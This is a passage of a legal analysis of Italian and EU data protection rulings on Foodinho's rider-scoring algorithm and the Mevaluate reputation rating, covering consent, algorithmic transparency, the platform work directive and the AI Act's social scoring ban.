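| Component | July 2019 | Florence, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed deliveries | 10% | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 15% | 33% |
| High-demand hours | 35% | 17% |
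| No-shows | Missed check-ins lowered efficiency | 5% |
| Efficiency, including accepting orders | 35% | Removed |
| Restaurant and shop ratings | 5% | Removed |

Removing the reward for accepting orders was an improvement. Foodinho also said that refusing or reassigning an order no longer affected a rider's score or chances of work. The first fine may have encouraged this, but article 47-quinquies already prohibited platforms from giving riders less work for refusing orders.

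Other parts of the new score were still hard on riders. Foodinho rescaled each component, and the total, against all riders in the same city, so that the lowest score became 0 and the highest became 5. A score *x* became 5 × (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest), so if the scores ran from 4 to 5, a rider with 4.5 would end up with 2.5. Small differences could therefore decide who booked first, and riders could fall behind without working any less. Customers' opinions also counted for more than twice as much in Florence as in the 2019 score, although the Garante had specifically warned about the misuse of feedback.

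Foodinho's data retention had worsened. In 2019 it kept maps of riders' routes for 10 months, which the Garante considered poorly justified. In December 2022 inspectors found routes going back to October 2018, and the company's new policy allowed it to keep location data for up to 10 years. Foodinho said it needed the data to calculate riders' earnings and justify invoices to the tax authorities. Those purposes might explain keeping the distance of each delivery, but they hardly explain keeping the whole route.

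Foodinho had also not restricted access to data as much as it had promised. In its defence to the first case, it had presented a new system of permissions by city. Yet in December 2022 a senior employee could still open a live map of orders and riders in any city in the world where Glovo operated. The evidence suggests that the first order changed the score more than it changed the company's handling of data.

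### The fines in court

Under the 2021 orders, either company could close its case by paying half the fine within the time limit for an appeal. Foodinho went to court in Milan, where the tribunal annulled its €2.6 million fine as disproportionate. In order 27189/2023 the Cassazione set that judgment aside and sent the case back.

The dispute partly concerned the GDPR's upper limit on fines for the most serious breaches, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a small turnover, the limit is €20 million, so a fine can exceed 4% of its turnover if it is still proportionate. The Cassazione also made clear that a tribunal that considers a fine too high can reduce it instead of annulling it. Its order reopened the case against Foodinho but did not decide how much the company had to pay.

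### From asking for explanations to a duty to disclose

The Garante's orders depended on inspections, and more than two years passed between the first visits and the decision against Deliveroo. In August 2022 a new article 1-bis of Legislative Decree 152/1997 gave workers and unions a more direct route to information. It requires companies to tell both about the automated systems they use to hire, manage, assess or monitor workers, or to end their contracts. Companies must explain each system's purpose and logic, the data and main parameters it uses, and the measures for correcting its decisions. The duty also covers people who are not employees but whose work the company organises.

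Foodinho told the Garante that it met this duty partly through a video for new riders, its website, a newsletter and voluntary meetings. The unions wanted more information about its algorithms. In 2023 labour judges in Palermo and Turin ordered Foodinho to provide it and treated its failure to do so as anti-union conduct. The unions won these cases through the Workers' Statute procedure that had looked too risky when they sued Deliveroo.

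Parliament narrowed the duty in the same year. It now covers only "fully" automated systems, which gives platforms a reason to repeat Foodinho's argument that people set the parameters. Companies also do not have to disclose what industrial or commercial secrecy protects, and this could include the formulas and weights that riders need to check a score.

EU Directive 2024/2831 on platform work is harder for platforms to avoid, because it also covers automated systems that only support human decisions. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their systems and how much each one matters, and must assess the systems' effects at least every two years. They may not collect personal data while people are neither working nor offering to work.

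The directive also requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The platform must give the person affected written reasons and, if they ask for a review, reply within two weeks. Foodinho's practice of blocking accounts first and checking later would not meet this standard. The directive also bans using facial recognition to identify a worker by searching a database of many people, but not necessarily to compare a selfie with that worker's own stored photo.

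Italy met the directive's deadline of 2 December 2026 with decree 208/2026.

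## Informed consent: the Mevaluate reputation rating

The rules on platform work protect people whose work an app organises. Mevaluate aimed to rate people for any purpose, from hiring to choosing a supplier. It relied on their consent, so the courts had to decide how much someone must know about a calculation before agreeing to it.

### How the rating works

Mevaluate's companies first described their plan to the Garante in June 2015, and in March 2016 they were still building the platform. The Garante therefore judged the platform's design before any member had received a rating.

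According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Piattaforma web per l'elaborazione di profili reputazionali* (2016), the process starts when a member uploads documents, such as official records, diplomas, references and awards for civic bravery. Members cannot vouch for themselves, so every document has to come from somebody else. A "reputational consultant" checks that the documents are genuine, and a control committee supervises the consultants. The Tribunale di Roma (2018) noted that the member chooses the consultant, who acts as both the member's adviser and the guarantor of the documents. This creates a conflict of interest, although an outside body certifies the consultants.

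An algorithm then calculates a rating in five parts. Three are letters, for a person's criminal, tax and civil court records. Each starts at A and can fall as far as Z. The other two are numbers from 0 to 100, one for education and one for work and civic engagement, which rise with a person's achievements. The best rating is A-A-A-100-100 and the worst is Z-Z-Z-0-0. Companies do not receive an education score.

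Other members can look up the rating and, with a detailed search, the documents behind it. Members can also create "profiles against" other people, for example by uploading a judgment against a contractor who failed to finish a job. A contractor who belongs to the association can upload documents in reply. Under the original plan, members could also create such profiles of non-members and earn royalties whenever somebody consulted a profile they had created. The Garante feared that this would encourage people to inform on each other.

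### The ban and the first appeal

The Garante objected mainly that no law provided for such a rating. Italy already had official ratings, such as a "legality rating" for companies, but statutes set out their main features. The Garante considered Mevaluate's private code of conduct a poor substitute for a statute, because a bad rating could deprive someone of a job or a service and damage their dignity.

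It also found that some people would not consent freely. Someone who joined only to answer a hostile profile would be acting under pressure. So would the workers, contractors and customers of Mevaluate's members, because Mevaluate wanted its members to add a contract clause requiring the other party to authorise the publication of their documents or lose the contract.

The Garante also objected that Mevaluate planned to collect a great deal of data without showing that it measured reliability. It noted that an award for bravery, for example, does not necessarily make someone more credible. Members could not contest the algorithm's assessment. The platform relied on simple passwords, encrypted only judicial data, and would keep hostile profiles for 12 months after a member left. Mevaluate had also failed to demonstrate that its algorithm worked. The Garante did not yet base its ban on members'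 inability to find out how the algorithm worked, which would decide the case in 2021.

In 2018 Judge Franca Mangano, of the Tribunale di Roma, rejected most of these objections. She held that private parties may organise systems for vouching for people without a special statute, much as private bodies certify quality. She reasoned that members uploaded their documents voluntarily and accepted an automated calculation by joining. She considered it enough that they knew in advance which categories counted and what scale of values applied, and she left the quality of the formula to be tested by the market.

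The argument that the market will judge the ratings is weak. Clients who find them useless can stop paying for them, but by then someone the formula underrates may have lost several contracts. The clients who turned that person down may never discover the mistake.

Mangano was more cautious about the contract clause. She reasoned that it was optional and was not part of the membership agreement. It might be acceptable for a senior manager but unlawful for an employee doing routine work, because the Workers' Statute prohibits employers from investigating matters irrelevant to a worker's professional ability.

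She also kept the ban on profiles of non-members, who had not consented, even where the documents were public. Mevaluate told the court that it had already stopped creating them. Galli notes, however, that by late 2023 the Crop News platform again let users report on non-members. These profiles show only news of an alleged offence or breach, without a rating or the supporting documents. Mangano's ruling covered every activity connected with profiles of non-members, so Associazione Mevaluate, the body it bound, probably could not have complied just by leaving out the rating.

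### The 2021 order, step by step

The Garante appealed, and in order 14381/2021 the Corte di Cassazione reasoned as follows:

1. Article 23 of the old Privacy Code requires valid consent to a "clearly identified" use of data.
2. People must therefore know the essential elements of that use beforehand, and the controller has to prove that it obtained suitable consent.
3. Mevaluate processes data in order to produce a rating, and the rating depends on how the algorithm works. The factors in the algorithm therefore matter to whether consent is valid.
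4. Joining the platform cannot include accepting the algorithm if members have no way of knowing its "executive scheme" and the elements it takes into account.

The third step is convincing here because the rating is the whole service. It would be less convincing for a shop that asked customers for their addresses and used an algorithm to plan its deliveries. The court also rejected the argument about the market, since clients' opinion of the ratings does not affect whether a member gave valid consent.

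The order did not prohibit reputation ratings or require Mevaluate to publish its source code. The court did not apply Article 22 of the GDPR, so it did not consider whether members could ask for a human to review their rating. It also did not rule on the contract clauses. Most importantly, it did not define "executive scheme", and the rest of the litigation depended on what that term meant.

### How much detail is enough?

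In June 2022 the Rome tribunal interpreted the term strictly. It found that members could learn from Mevaluate's rules, the "Code of Universal Reputation", only whether one factor counted for more than another. The tribunal wanted the "specific weight" of each factor and an explanation of how the factors interacted.

Galli quotes two passages from the code that show what was missing. Under one, a recent fact counts for more than an identical older one, but members cannot tell whether the system measures age in days, months or years, or where it separates recent facts from older ones. Under the other, sums owed in civil cases fall into five bands, each with a weight proportional to the seriousness of the breach, but the code does not define seriousness.

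Mevaluate appealed, arguing that the tribunal had wrongly demanded the mathematics of the algorithm, and that it had in any case made this available through its European patent documents. The Cassazione ruled in its favour in order 28358/2023. According to the reasoning quoted in QuotidianoPiù (2023), applicants must be able to know the algorithm as a reliable procedure, described unambiguously and in detail, that leads to a result in a finite time. They do not have to see or understand the mathematical version. The court could not see why the tribunal had asked for a "specific weight", which it called a scientific term for the relation between a material's weight and its volume. Members might disagree with Mevaluate's criteria, but consent required only that the parameters be "sufficiently determined".

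QuotidianoPiù also mistakenly reported that the Cassazione had sent the case back to the lower court. The October digest of the Corte di Cassazione (2023) records that the court quashed the judgment and decided the merits itself, so the Rome tribunal had nothing to rehear. After such a ruling, only exceptional remedies remain, such as revocation for a factual error. The digest also dates the order 10 October, whereas Galli gives 6 October. The numbers of neighbouring orders support the later date.

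### Two offences with the same score

Galli uses an invented example to show why the weights matter. In it, the system gives each type of offence a starting value and then applies a weight. The table also covers the possibility that the system divides by the weight, because Mevaluate's system can use different operations for different facts.

| Offence | Value | Weight | Value × weight | Value ÷ weight |
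|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious assault | 10 | 5 | 50 | 2 |
| Public indecency | 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.5 |

If the system multiplies, the two offences lower the rating equally, and if the weight for indecency were 11 instead of 10, the minor offence would lower it more than the assault. If the system divides, the assault lowers the rating four times as much as the minor offence.

Mevaluate's code lists types of crime in order of seriousness, with crimes against the person near the top and crimes against public morality at the bottom. A member who had read the list would expect an assault to lower a rating far more than a crime against public morality, but all the results in the table are consistent with the list.

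Suppose that Carla, who has an old conviction for assault, is deciding whether to join. She knows that convictions lower the first letter of her rating and that their effect fades with time. But she cannot tell whether she would get a B or a P, which could decide whether joining would help or harm her career. Her consent would still have some meaning, since she knows what data Mevaluate will use and for what purpose, but she doesn't know enough to judge the main risk.

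Mevaluate might be able to inform Carla without publishing the weights. It offers a profile without supporting documents, which gives members a provisional, unpublished rating. If Carla could enter her conviction, see the result and leave, she would learn what matters most to her without seeing any formula. She would still have to agree to the trial calculation without knowing how it worked, and one result would not show her how another court case might change her rating. But her consent to publication would be much better informed.

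### Was the court right in 2023?

Galli argues that the Cassazione should have ruled against Mevaluate under the court's own test, because a rule that recent facts count for more, with no time bands, is neither detailed nor unambiguous. He also defends the tribunal's use of "specific weight", because the system applies numerical weights to facts.

A later document from Crop News and Mevaluate explains one member's rating in more detail, covering the values, the weights, the operations that combine them and special rules for some cases. For example, if someone commits the same type of offence twice, the system no longer discounts it for age. Galli still finds the document inadequate because it does not explain how Mevaluate chose these settings. He asks for the reasons behind the numbers, such as whether the weights for crimes follow the penalties in the criminal code, but not for the full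 table. His own example suggests that this would not be enough, because Carla would learn more from the numbers, or from a few worked cases, than from the principles behind them.

Galli also criticises the court for not addressing whether the patent documents could fill the gaps. He thinks they could not, because a controller has to give people the information directly. The patent version also seems to differ in places from the explanation given to the member.

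There is a good case for the court's general approach. Students sit exams without seeing the marking scheme, and few people would say they hadn't really agreed to take them. The old Code required controllers to explain the purposes and methods of processing, which is different from letting people predict the result. Many members would gain nothing from a spreadsheet of coefficients, while competitors could copy it and some members could use it to decide which documents to leave out. Mevaluate's algorithm also follows fixed steps, so its designers can describe it in words, which is much harder with a system that learns its rules from data.

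These arguments justify not requiring the mathematics, but they do not show that Mevaluate's description was clear enough. The court treated the tribunal's request for weights as a request for mathematics. Mevaluate could have met much of that request in ordinary language, for example by telling members that a conviction counts in full for five years and half as much after that.

### When refusing a rating is costly

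Even a perfect explanation would not help someone who cannot realistically refuse. If an employer considers only applicants with a rating, a job seeker who understands every weight in the algorithm still has to accept being rated or look elsewhere. Even without a formal requirement, clients may assume that anyone without a rating has something to hide once people with good ratings start to publish them.

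The Garante had raised this problem in 2016, when it objected to consent given under the threat of losing a contract. Donini (2017) points out in *Profilazione reputazionale e tutela del lavoratore* that the service was not limited to employment, so the same pressure could affect suppliers and customers. The Cassazione never ruled on this problem. In both 2021 and 2023 it decided the appeal on the information given to members and did not address the contract clauses. Those clauses included a penalty for members who withdrew permission to publish a negative profile after breaking their duty to supply truthful data. Galli finds the omission in 2023 hard to understand, since consent must be free as well as informed.

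Galli would also treat calculating a rating and publishing it as separate legal questions. In his view, Mevaluate did not need separate consent to calculate a rating that a member had ordered, because the calculation was necessary to perform the contract, but it did need consent to publish the result. Whether it relied on the contract or on consent, it could use only the data it needed. He therefore disagrees with the court's view that the choice of data could not be challenged because members had consented.

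Limits on the data, a right to contest the score and restrictions on who may demand a score are a better starting point than consent alone, because they would protect people who have little choice about being rated. People would still need to be informed, because they cannot contest a score they do not understand.

### Mevaluate under current EU law

The GDPR provides some of these protections if Article 22 applies. It may not apply here, because Mevaluate only calculates a rating, and somebody else decides whether to hire the person or sign the contract.

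The EU Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023, two months after the final Mevaluate order. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise people might be unable to find out how they were scored, because the agency would deny making a decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

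Whether Mevaluate's rating meets this test depends on how clients use it. It probably does if an employer automatically rejects everyone whose criminal rating is below C, but it may not if the employer reads the documents and interviews the applicant. Mevaluate could cite its human consultants, but Galli observes that they check documents and do not appear to correct the calculation. If Article 22 applied, the 2016 plan would have failed its safeguards because members could not contest the algorithm's assessment.

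*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned the explanation that people can demand after an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

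The EU court therefore agrees with the Cassazione that people do not need the mathematics, but it expects a fuller explanation in plain language. Mevaluate might have to tell Carla, for instance, that without her conviction she would have received an A instead of an F. The two standards do not directly conflict, because the Austrian case concerned access to information after a decision, while the Cassazione was ruling on prior consent under the old Code. But a company that gave its members only general criteria, and could not explain an individual rating on request, would be taking a serious risk under the GDPR.

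The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some social scoring. The 2021 draft that Galli examined covered only public authorities and those acting for them, but the final ban, in force since February 2025, also covers private companies. It applies when an AI system evaluates people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is either disproportionate to the behaviour or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. An employer's rejection of a warehouse worker because of an old private debt might count as such treatment. The ban has no exception for people who agreed to be scored.

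Even so, the ban probably does not apply to Mevaluate. Under the Act, an AI system must infer how to produce its results, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Galli describes Mevaluate's algorithm as a fixed sequence of instructions. If Mevaluate trained a model to produce similar ratings, the ban could apply, although the effect on the people rated might be the same. Galli had criticised the draft for this reason, arguing that the law should target risky practices whatever technology a company uses.
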